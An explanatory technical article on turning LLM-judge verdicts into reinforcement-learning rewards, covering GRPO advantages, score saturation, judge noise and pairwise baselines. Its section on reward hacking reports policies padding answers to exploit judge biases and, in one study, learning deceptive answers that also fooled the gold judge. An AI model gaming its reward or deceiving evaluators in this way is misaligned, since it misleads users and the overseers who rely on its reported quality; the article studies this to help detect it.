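# Pointwise, pairwise and reference-anchored judging as rewards in reinforcement learning

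## How a judge's verdict becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model, called the policy, by having it write answers, giving each answer a number called the reward, and adjusting the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. A short script can compute the reward when a mathematics problem has a known result or a program has to pass a set of tests. No script can do that for an essay, a summary or a piece of advice, so developers use a second language model, called the judge, which takes the answer as input and returns a verdict.

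Judges of this kind developed from two earlier practices. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model to their choices, and the reward model scores the policy's answers. The other is chatbot evaluation, where researchers began asking strong language models for verdicts because human raters are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) divided that practice into comparing two answers, grading a single answer, and grading with a reference solution, and noted that evaluators can combine them.

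The same formats now serve as training rewards, which is a harder use than evaluation. A judge used for evaluation ranks a fixed set of answers once, while a judge used for training rates answers from a policy that changes after every batch of verdicts. Over many updates, a small bias in the judge can therefore have a large effect on the policy's behavior.

### From sampled answers to an update

The algorithm in most of the work on judge rewards is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. For each prompt the policy samples a group of answers. The training run in *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, the one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 16, and Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used 8. The judge gives every answer a reward, and GRPO turns the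 rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the size of the group, $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages it. Subtracting the mean shows how an answer scored relative to the other answers to the same prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation puts every group on the same scale, whether the judge's scores are far apart or close together.

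The update then raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. All tokens in an answer share one advantage, so a clumsy sentence in a good answer is reinforced along with the rest. To keep the policy from changing too much, GRPO clips the update once a token's probability has moved too far from its value at sampling time. It can also add a penalty for distance from the starting policy, which is the model before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues left out this penalty because it did not improve their results.

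An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains an extra model to predict how much reward to expect and credits an answer for beating the prediction. GRPO drops the extra model and uses the group's average reward in place of the prediction. This takes less compute, but it also affects the choice of judge.

A strict judge and a lenient one can produce the same update, because subtracting the mean removes any constant added to every score. Normalization can also remove the size of a gap. Scores of 9, 9, 9 and 8 yield exactly the same advantages as scores of 9, 9, 9 and 0, even though the judge rated the last answer worthless in the second case. If all the scores are equal, the advantages are zero, so the policy learns as little from four equally bad answers as from four equally good ones, or from four unequal answers that the judge cannot tell apart. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable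 Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that the more answers in a group share the same score, the closer their advantages come to zero, "however many of those rollouts were wrong" (a rollout is a sampled answer). This is why training stalls when scores saturate, with most answers at the top score.

GRPO makes the reward from every judging format relative. Even when a judge scores each answer alone, GRPO compares the scores afterwards. The formats differ in whether the judge compares the answers with both texts in view, or GRPO compares only the scores that the judge gave them separately.

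### What the judge gets as input

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) denotes pointwise judging as $J(a)$, where $J$ is the judge and $a$ is the answer under review. Pairwise judging is $J(a, b)$, where $b$ is a second answer, and reference-anchored judging is $J(a, r)$, where $r$ is a reference answer with the content a good answer should have.

**Pointwise judging** asks for a score. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge rate one response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity; Liu and colleagues used whole numbers from 0 to 9. The simplest reward is the integer that the judge prints. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it prints one, and those probabilities carry more information than the winning digit. The expected score uses them all:

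$$s = \sum_x x \, p(x)$$

where $x$ runs over the possible scores and $p(x)$ is the judge's probability for each. A judge with 60 percent on 9 and 40 percent on 8 prints a 9, but its expected score is 8.6. Liu and colleagues rewarded their policies this way to get a signal that discriminates better.

Ties among printed integers are common enough to make this worthwhile. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had judges score pairs of answers on a nine-point scale and took the most likely score for each answer. GPT-4o tied on 17 percent of the pairs and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on 35 percent. They also found that when the judge writes out its reasoning before the score, the probabilities tend to concentrate on a single number, which moves the expected score closer to that integer.

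A classic reward model is also pointwise, even though it is trained on comparisons, because the format depends on what the judge receives when it assigns the reward. Once trained, the model takes one answer and returns one number. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training method, which widens the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers without constraining the absolute level of either.

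In **pairwise judging**, the judge picks the better of two answers. GRPO needs a number for each answer rather than a verdict on a pair, so someone has to choose which other answer to compare each one with.

The judge can compare the policy's response with a baseline answer that stays the same throughout training. Evaluators have long used such baselines. The AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark compares each model's response with a stored one from GPT-4-Turbo, and *AERO* (2026) reports results on that benchmark as well as how often the trained policy's response beats one from the initial policy. A trainer can turn either comparison into a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

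The baseline can also be updated during training. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version in which the current policy generates one extra answer by always choosing its most probable next token. The reward for a sampled answer is the probability that the judge prefers it to this baseline, which improves as the policy does.

The judge can also compare the sampled answers with each other. The ranking method in *RRC* does this for every pair and rewards each answer in proportion to its wins; dividing the wins by the number of opponents gives a win rate between 0 and 1. Four answers need 6 comparisons, sixteen need 120, and 64 would need 2,016. To reduce the number, Wang and colleagues offer a variant that compares every sampled answer with a few anchor answers from the starting policy, which brings back a baseline. *Writing-Zero* (2025), on training a model for creative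 writing, instead draws one answer at random from each group and compares the others with it. Each gets +1 for a win and −1 otherwise, and these numbers are used directly as advantages. If the drawn answer is so strong or so weak that nearly all verdicts are the same, the algorithm discards the prompt.

Any pairwise judge may favor whichever answer comes first (or second) in its prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* describes a conservative remedy, which is to run the judge twice with the order swapped and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This doubles the number of judge calls. A pairwise judge can also be intransitive, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, in which case win rates no longer reflect a single ranking by quality.

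Some judges compare answers with each other, as a pairwise judge does, but also give each one a score, as a pointwise judge does. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduces one that takes a whole group of answers in a single call and returns both a score for each and a ranking.

### A rival to beat or a key to match

In **reference-anchored judging**, the judge receives a reference answer, written by an expert or a stronger model, and assesses how well the policy's answer agrees with it. Comparison with a baseline can use the same two texts, but the judge's instruction is different, and that instruction determines what the policy learns.

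When the judge compares the policy's answer with a baseline, it rewards any improvement it recognizes, however far the answer departs from the baseline. If the judge is given a reference answer instead, it rewards agreement, so a departure lowers the reward even when it is an improvement, unless the prompt tells the judge to allow for such cases.

Papers use the word "reference" both for a rival response and for an answer key. The stored GPT-4-Turbo response in AlpacaEval and the policy's own extra answer in *RRC* are both called a "reference response", though both are rivals. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a "reference output" is an answer key. One of the paper's two main prompts reads, "Your goal is to determine which output demonstrates closer similarity to the reference." The judge compares two candidates using the reference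 as the standard, so this prompt combines pairwise and reference-anchored judging. Under the other prompt, the judge decides which candidate follows the instruction better, using the reference to check facts and as an example of a successful response, but the prompt still discourages content that goes beyond the reference.

One intermediate case is a grading prompt in *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (2025), which tells the judge that the reference may not be the only possible answer and represents only a four on a five-point scale. An answer better than the reference can therefore, in principle, score a five.

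How well matching the reference works as a goal depends on the task. It is the right goal when the prompt asks for the boiling point of ethanol, because no answer improves on the correct one. A prompt for a short story has many good answers, and the reference is only one of them.

### Four answers through the formats

An invented example puts numbers on these differences. A runner with an old knee injury asks for a plan for a first marathon, and the policy samples four answers:

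- A builds the plan around the knee and explains why.
- B adapts the plan but explains nothing.
- C gives a sound standard plan with a passing remark about the knee.
- D gives a standard plan in which the weekly distance rises too fast.

Quality clearly falls from A to D. A stored text, a competent standard plan that ignores the knee, is a little worse than C and better than D.

| Format | Rewards for A, B, C, D | Advantages for A, B, C, D |
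|---|---|---|
| Integer score from 0 to 9 | 9, 9, 9, 8 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| Expected score | 8.9, 8.8, 8.6, 8.3 | +1.09, +0.65, −0.22, −1.53 |
| Stored text as the rival | 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| Renewed baseline, between B and C in quality | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Win rate over siblings | 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Stored text as the key, agreement from 0 to 9 | 4, 6, 9, 7 | −1.39, −0.28, +1.39, +0.28 |

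The table uses the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of answers in the group. *PearlVLA* (2026), a paper on planning actions for robots, also uses this version in GRPO's advantage, and adds a tiny constant to the denominator so that a group of identical rewards gets advantages of zero. Software that divides by one less than the number of answers gives slightly smaller advantages in the same proportions.

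The integer score is pointwise and the fixed rival is pairwise, yet they produce identical values. Both separate only D from the other answers, so A is reinforced no more than C. A pairwise judge therefore does not by itself guarantee a finer signal. Comparing an answer with a single opponent yields one bit, and the opponent's quality determines where the answers are divided. The renewed baseline divides them between B and C. A baseline weaker than D would lose to all four answers, leaving each with a training signal of zero.

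The expected score recovers the full order from the same pointwise judge, but A leads B by only a tenth of a point. Dividing by the standard deviation turns that gap into a difference of 0.44 in advantage. The gap may reflect a difference in quality that integer scores would have hidden, or it may be noise in the judge's probabilities. The formula cannot distinguish the two, so training amplifies the gap in either case.

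Sibling win rates give the most evenly spaced rewards, perhaps too evenly spaced, because the spacing comes from the counting. If a judge ranks four answers consistently, they get three, two, one and no wins, whether A is far better than B or only slightly better. Win counts therefore preserve the order of the answers but not the distances between them, although Wang and colleagues want a reward to reflect those distances and argue that counting wins does this.

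The last row differs only in using the stored text as an answer key instead of a rival answer. This change makes A, which the rival helped to reward, the most discouraged answer in the group, because A is mostly about a knee that the reference never mentions. D, a flawed copy of the reference's standard plan, is mildly encouraged. This is an extreme case, because the judge applies the reference literally and the reference is mediocre. A reference as good as A would produce the right order. If the judge used the key only to mark answers as acceptable or not, the scores could also be 1, 1, 1, 0, which would give the same advantages as the rival.

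### When the reward rises and the quality does not

Real judges, unlike the one assumed so far, make gross mistakes about quality, and some of these mistakes are easy to provoke. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reports that some judges preferred an answer padded with reworded copies of its own list items, which added no new information. A policy can learn to exploit this through ordinary training. If longer answers score higher, the longer samples get positive advantages, the next batch runs longer, and the process repeats.

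The result is reward hacking, in which the training reward rises but the quality it stands for does not. Some definitions are narrower. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the term "overoptimization" for cases where further gains in the training reward strictly lower the true reward. The broader definition is more useful for comparing judging formats, because a policy that spends a thousand steps learning to pad its answers has gone wrong even if the answers get no worse.

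The training reward rises whether or not the policy is hacking it, so detecting reward hacking takes a gold measure, meaning a stronger judge or a set of known correct answers that is never used to reward the policy. The idea goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. As a policy optimized the proxy, the gold reward first rose and then fell.

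Aouad and colleagues have since modeled how the amount of training data for the proxy limits the gain. In their model, a policy's maximum true improvement grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of two quantities: how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model fit this closely. Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the ceiling on improvement slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 40 percent, and a policy that keeps moving after it reaches the ceiling risks overoptimizing.

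Gold measures come in several designs. Liu and colleagues used the open model gpt-oss-120b both to label data for their smaller training judges and to grade the finished policies. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies policies trained on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that the judge checks off. Its evaluator compares two anonymous responses without seeing the rubric, and a win counts only if it holds when the order is swapped. Because the evaluator never sees the rubric, the policy cannot benefit from the rubric's quirks, but the training judge and the evaluator may still share a weakness. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, some policies learned to write deceptive answers that also scored well with the gold judge. A gold measure can therefore expose reward hacking, but a good result does not prove that none has occurred.

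Each format thus needs to be assessed on three points: whether it separates answers of different quality within a group, whether it keeps separating them as the policy improves and its answers become uniformly good, and whether the policy can raise its reward by fooling the judge. Much of the research on judges deals with accuracy, which bears mainly on the first point, although Yu and colleagues also stress that a good reward model needs enough variance in its rewards. The second and third goals may conflict, because as long as the reward still separates answers, training keeps pushing the policy towards whatever the judge prefers, including what it prefers by mistake.

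## What the mathematics says about coarse scores and beaten baselines

A judge can put every pair of answers in the right order and still train a policy poorly. Suppose it correctly ranks the four marathon plans but scores them 8.904, 8.903, 8.902 and 8.901. Moving from the worst plan to the best gains the policy almost no reward, so training has almost no signal to follow. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this observation in theorems. The same reasoning applies to judges that give whole-number scores and judges that compare every answer with one fixed baseline.

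### Accuracy without spread

Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is the share of answer pairs that it puts in the right order. It ignores how far apart the scores are. Reward variance measures exactly that. For a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$,

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

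where $y$ and $y'$ are two answers that the policy samples independently and $\bar r$ is its average reward on the prompt. The right-hand form is the easier one to picture: draw two answers, square the gap between their rewards, and average over many draws.

The link to training comes from the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model raises the average reward fastest:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - \bar r)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

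Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Each answer is weighted by $r - \bar r$, its reward minus the average, so the weights are all small if every reward is close to the average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the norm of the gradient is at most the standard deviation of the reward times the root-mean-square norm of $\nabla \log \pi$.

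Razin and colleagues proved that a gradient that starts small does not grow quickly, because the higher derivatives vanish along with it. They show in their first theorem that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of minus one third. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound holds for both the training reward and the true reward, however accurate the reward model is. It is only a lower bound on the time, so high variance does not guarantee fast progress.

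A second theorem concerns a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable number for each possible answer. It shows that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can train this policy arbitrarily slowly, while one that ranks almost every answer wrongly can raise the true reward quickly by giving one good answer a much higher reward than the rest. Accuracy alone therefore cannot predict how well a reward model trains a policy.

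The variance of a judge's scores also depends on the policy. If a judge separates bad plans from mediocre ones, its scores vary widely while the policy writes both, but hardly at all once the policy writes only good plans. Razin and colleagues state this as a theorem that different reward models are best for different starting policies. Saturation is the same problem within a single run, where the judge stays fixed while the policy moves towards plans that all get nearly the same score.

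The policy trained in the experiments was a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and a strong reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. Five weaker reward models were trained on ArmoRM's preferences, with different shares of their training pairs coming from the policy's own answers. A sixth was ArmoRM with the gaps between its scores reduced but their order unchanged. It had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11. The other five ordered only 59 to 66 percent of the policy's own answer pairs correctly, but had variances from 0.31 to 0.63.

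Training with the flattened model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, some of the learned models even did better than unaltered ArmoRM, whose variance was 0.26. After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward, and the average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. Accuracy alone had a slight negative correlation, in large part because the small set of models included the deliberately flattened one.

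In longer runs, however, the true reward stopped rising sooner with the learned models and could then fall as reward hacking set in. In a separate test of publicly available reward models, one model had the highest variance for every starting policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in the model's own score, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward did not benefit. Variance therefore determines how fast the policy moves towards what the reward measures, whether or not the reward measures quality.

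Those runs used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that subtracts an average of the group's rewards but does not divide by their standard deviation. GRPO's division would undo a uniform compression of the scores, so 8.904, 8.903, 8.902 and 8.901 would get the same advantages as 9, 8, 7 and 6. This would solve the problem of low variance only if the judge were exact. A judge that prints integers rounds all four scores to 9, leaving no differences to rescale, and if a judge's scores are noisy in the third decimal place, the division enlarges the noise along with the signal.

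### How often a whole group ties

Suppose each answer to a prompt gets the top score with probability $p$. All $G$ answers in a group then tie at the top score with probability $p^G$.

| Chance of the top score | All tied, 8 answers | All tied, 16 answers | All tied, 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 3% | under 0.1% | about 0% |
| 0.80 | 17% | 3% | about 0% |
| 0.95 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

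A group is wasted when all its answers tie. With groups of eight, this happens rarely if the judge gives top marks 64 percent of the time, but it happens to two thirds of groups if the judge does so 95 percent of the time. Larger groups tie less often but require more sampling and judging, and at 99 percent even groups of 64 tie more than half the time.

Using the average of $p$ over all prompts underestimates how often groups tie. Suppose half the prompts in a training set are easy, with $p = 0.95$, and half are hard, with $p = 0.33$. The average is 0.64, for which the table gives a tie rate of 3 percent. But the easy half ties 66 percent of the time and the hard half almost never, so 33 percent of all groups tie at the top. This happens because the curve $p^8$ bends upwards, so a few very easy prompts add more ties than the same number of hard prompts remove.

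Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied this calculation to 215,608 mathematics problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rate $p$ on each, measured over 64 attempts. With rewards of 1 and 0, a group of $G$ attempts gives no signal if all succeed or all fail, which has probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. By this formula, 44 percent of the problems would give no signal at a group size of eight, and 17 percent still would at 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43 percent, close to the calculated figure. An automatic checker graded these attempts. The same arithmetic applies to a judge of essays, but the spread of $p$ will be different, so how often real judges saturate has to be measured.

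In a simulated run that started from these success rates, the share of tied groups rose towards one during training, because responses to prompts the policy had mastered all received the same score. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, addresses this by discarding tied groups and drawing new ones until it has a mixed group. This rule made training fastest in the simulation but required 3.5 times as many samples. Every mixed group contains a real success and a real failure if the checker never errs, but a judge's scores can also differ through error, and the rule keeps those groups too.

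### One 9 among seven 10s

In a group with seven 10s and one 9, the mean is 9.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Each 10 gets an advantage of +0.38, and the 9 gets −2.65. A 0 in place of the 9 would also get −2.65, because normalization removes the size of the gap.

For rewards with two levels, Bay and Yearick showed that GRPO's update for a prompt equals the difference between the average pull of the higher-scored answers and that of the lower-scored ones, times

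$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $k$ is the number of answers with the higher score. For an even split of eight answers $\sigma$ is 0.5, and for seven against one it is 0.33. The lone 9 therefore produces an update two thirds as strong as an even split between excellent and worthless answers would.

*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that when a group has two answers, the policy update depends on which reward is higher, but not on the size of the gap. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) traces this to dividing by the group's standard deviation, which keeps only the sign of the difference. A pointwise judge that scores two answers 9.01 and 9.00 therefore has the same effect as a pairwise judge that prefers the first.

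Whether this matters depends on why the judge gave a 9 instead of a 10. Suppose all eight answers deserve a 10 and the judge gives a stray 9 one time in twenty. Then $p$ is 0.95, two thirds of the groups tie, and every update from the remaining third is noise. Variation of this size is common. *OSReward* (2026), which studies judges that assess computer-using agents, found that rerunning a judge on the same input changed 6 to 9 percent of its verdicts.

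Rewording an answer can also change its score. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three judges score travel plans for groups, then rewrote each plan in 55 ways that kept its content. Scores for medium- and high-quality plans varied across rewrites with a standard deviation of about 0.8 to 1.1 points, depending on the number of travelers. A one-point gap on this task is therefore no more than the judge's typical error, though a plan that must please several people is harder to score than most answers.

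They also worked out what such errors do to GRPO. Let the signal-to-noise ratio be the variance of the true quality gaps in a group divided by the variance of the judge's error. With normally distributed errors, an answer one standard deviation from the group's true mean gets an advantage with the right sign with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}}}{\sqrt{1 - 1/G}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For eight answers this comes to 86 percent when signal and noise are equally large, and to 63 percent when the signal is a tenth of the noise. As a policy improves and its answers become more alike, the true gaps shrink while the judge's error stays, so the ratio falls during training even if the judge gets no worse.

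Errors unrelated to the text cancel out over many groups and mainly waste training steps, but a systematic bias does not cancel out. If the judge scores shorter answers slightly lower, the lone 9 will be the shortest answer more often than by chance, and the division makes that small bias count as much as a real difference in quality.

### Leaving out the division, or calling close scores a tie

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. The lone 9 then gets −0.875 and a lone 0 gets −8.75, so the result again reflects the size of the gap. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations (2025)* tested this change with a reward model that returns closely spaced decimal scores. Training without the division raised Llama-3.1-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7 to 52.6 percent, and its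 score on creative writing prompts from 61.1 to 68.1. On mathematics problems where a checker gave a reward of 1 or 0, the division made little difference. The paper's explanation is that normalization helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together, as they are with a nearly saturated judge.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) quantify this contrast in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*. In groups of eight with rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation of any mixed group lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it changes the scale of one mixed group relative to another by a factor of at most 1.51. Fractional rewards have no such limit. If the reward is the share of 40 people who recommended an item, and only one item in a group has any votes, that item gets the same advantage whether it has one vote or all 40, so the single vote is amplified fortyfold.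 One of their runs with fractional rewards broke down after about 850 steps, but another trained normally once they controlled the length of its answers, so the formula describes a worst case. They also tried dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps the overall scale steady without inflating groups whose rewards barely differ.

The division can also spoil a reward whose size matters. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains a model to forecast events, using a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities most. With the division, the forecasts became steadily more overconfident, while the share of correct top predictions stayed about the same.

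Dropping the division can slow learning on hard prompts. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 0.99, while Dr. GRPO reached 0.88 in the same number of steps. When one answer in eight succeeds on a hard problem, that answer should be strongly reinforced, and the division does this. But it also amplifies a rare score that the judge gave by mistake, so whether to keep the division depends on how far one trusts the judge.

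Another approach is to treat close scores as equal. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) lets an evaluator declare a tie whenever two scores differ by no more than a set tolerance, and recommends a small positive value. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar margin when training the judge itself. In one version, a score for the preferred answer earns a reward only if it exceeds the upper confidence limit of the rejected answer's scores. Applied to a policy's rewards, a tolerance of one point would turn seven 10s and a 9 into a full tie, which would remove the spurious update but also the update when the 9 was deserved. A wide enough tolerance would bring saturation back.

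Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, avoid the sharp cutoff. They give every answer an interval of plausible rewards and shrink each pairwise difference according to the widths of the two intervals:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\lambda}{h_i + h_j + \lambda}\,(c_i - c_j)$$

Here $c$ is the middle of an interval, $h$ is half its width, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly uncertainty counts. If the intervals shrink to points, this is the advantage in Dr. GRPO. If they are all equally wide, every advantage shrinks by the same factor, which amounts to a lower learning rate. The method matters when the judge's uncertainty varies between answers. In the paper's example, three answers have midpoints of 0.65, 0.53 and 0.43, and the best one has a wide interval. Using midpoints alone gives the middle answer a slightly negative advantage. Giving less weight to its uncertain comparison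 with the best answer makes the advantage slightly positive, which agrees with the true rewards in the example.

On reasoning benchmarks, Range-GRPO's average accuracy was 5.2 percent higher in relative terms than the best competing method's on familiar tasks, and 7.0 percent higher on unfamiliar ones. But its intervals depend on a set of answers with known correct rewards, which is hard to obtain for essays and advice.

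### What the judge's probabilities can restore

The expected score can break ties between printed integers. Suppose the judge puts 90 percent on 9 and 10 percent on 8 for one answer, and 60 and 40 percent for another. It prints 9 for both, but their expected scores are 8.9 and 8.6, which recover the order of the answers and give a rough measure of the distance between them. Answers with different expected scores cannot tie, so $p^G$ no longer applies to a group of them.

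Wang and colleagues prove in *TrustJudge* that integer scoring loses information that expected scores can keep. They construct two probability distributions over scores that give the same integer score but different averages. Expected scores also lose information, since a judge certain of 9 and a judge split evenly between 8 and 10 both have an expected score of 9.

The same method works for yes-or-no verdicts. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", and notes that sampled verdicts produce many ties and discard most of the ranking information. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes such a probability for each criterion on a list and combines the results into one score. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) use a trained reward model that assigns probabilities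 to five grades on each of five criteria. They average the grades to form part of a reward for GRPO.

In the study of judgment distributions by Wang and colleagues, when GPT-4o's most likely scores for two answers tied on the nine-point scale, its expected score agreed with the human preference 72 percent of the time. The figure for Llama-3.1-8B was 69 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent. The gap recovered by the decimals therefore reflects real differences in quality, though with a good deal of error. Agreement could be lower during training, because the answers in a GRPO group may differ less than the benchmark pairs, which had a known better answer.

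A finer whole-number scale is a weaker remedy. When the scale went from nine points to 99, Llama's ties fell from 35 to 24 percent, but GPT-4o's rose from 17 to 20 percent. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, found that the best score range varies by judge and dataset, while expected scores usually beat printed ones.

Written reasoning can undo this gain because it tends to concentrate the probabilities on one number. By the time the judge gives its score, it has already written that the plan handles the knee well but explains little, and that this merits a 9. In Wang and colleagues' tests, reasoning reduced the average spread of GPT-4o's pointwise scores from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on the nine-point scale. For Llama, the spread fell from 0.8 to 0.5, and the accuracy of its expected score on one benchmark fell from 79.3 to 72.7 percent.

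The uncertainty has not gone away. It has moved from the number to the reasoning:

$$p(x) = \sum_z p(z)\,p(x \mid z)$$

where $z$ is a line of reasoning the judge might write. For the answer worth 8.6, perhaps 60 percent of the possible reasonings end in a confident 9 and 40 percent in a confident 8. The expected score after any one of them is close to 9.0 or 8.0, hardly better than a printed integer. If the judge always writes its most probable reasoning, both answers score 9 and tie again. If it samples its reasoning, the tie gives way to chance.

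*Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) uses the judge's most probable output because, at a higher sampling temperature, the judge's written critique sometimes changed and the score changed with it. The paper mentions averaging over several sampled critiques as an alternative that takes more compute.

For the two answers above, one sampled verdict each puts them in the right order 36 percent, ties them 58 percent and reverses them 6 percent of the time. Averaging $n$ verdicts per answer divides the variance by $n$, so the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.33/n}$. The true gap of 0.3 is twice that size at about 15 verdicts per answer. For a group of eight answers, that takes 120 judge calls, whereas comparing every pair once takes 28.

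Averaging repeated scores also removes only the variation between repeats. Gemini-3-Flash, one of the judges in Zheng and colleagues' travel-plan test, gave identical scores to repeats of the same text, but for some plans its scores across rewrites had a standard deviation of more than one point. Averaging fifteen of its scores for the same text would not reduce that variation. A policy words its answers in many ways and earns more reward for the wordings the judge happens to score higher.

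### A baseline the policy usually beats

Pairwise judging does not avoid all of these problems when the baseline answer is fixed, even though a comparison needs no scale. The reward then depends only on the policy's answer. It is the probability that this answer beats one particular text, which is an ordinary score with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1.

If the judge returns a win or a loss and the policy wins with probability $p$, the reward has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at even odds and 0.0475 at a 95 percent win rate. The formula for ties also applies here, so when eight answers each win 95 percent of the time, all eight win in 66 percent of groups.

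Asking the judge for a probability of winning prevents exact ties but does not prevent flattening. The usual model of comparisons, Bradley–Terry, gives each answer a strength $s$ and sets the chance that answer $y$ beats baseline $b$ at

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_y - s_b)}}$$

The slope of this curve is $P(1-P)$, the rate at which the probability of winning rises with strength. It is 0.25 where the two answers being compared are equally strong and just under 0.05 at a 95 percent win rate. Two answers from the policy that differ by 0.4 in strength therefore get rewards about 0.10 apart when the policy and the baseline are equally strong, and about 0.02 apart when the policy wins 95 percent of the time.

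| Win rate against the baseline | Slope | All 8 answers win or all lose | Verdicts needed to detect the same small difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 17% | 1.6 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 66% | 5.3 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 92% | 25 |

The last column sets the number at even odds to 1. It follows from the other quantities because the signal shrinks in proportion to the slope, while the noise in a sampled verdict shrinks only in proportion to the square root of the variance.

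As the win rate rises, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation changes how updates are distributed across groups more than how much they shrink on average. Without the division, the average update at a 95 percent win rate is 19 percent of its size at even odds. With it, Bay and Yearick's figures for groups of eight imply about 25 percent. Most groups contribute nothing, and the few that contain a loss produce large updates, with a single loss receiving an advantage of −2.65. If the judge returns probabilities, the division scales the small gaps between them back up to full size, along with any errors.

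Learning speed is symmetric around a 50 percent win rate, so a very strong baseline is no better than a very weak one. A policy that wins 5 percent of its comparisons learns as slowly as one that wins 95 percent. With one baseline per prompt, the baselines can be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others even when the overall win rate is 50 percent.

### Stronger, several or renewed baselines

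The simplest remedy is to replace a beaten baseline with a stronger answer. In the Bradley–Terry model, raising the baseline's strength by 2.9 turns a 95 percent win rate back into 50 percent and restores the full slope. The remedy is temporary, because the policy keeps improving until it reaches the flat part of the curve again. Someone then has to find an even stronger answer, which becomes difficult once the policy writes better than the model that supplied the baselines.

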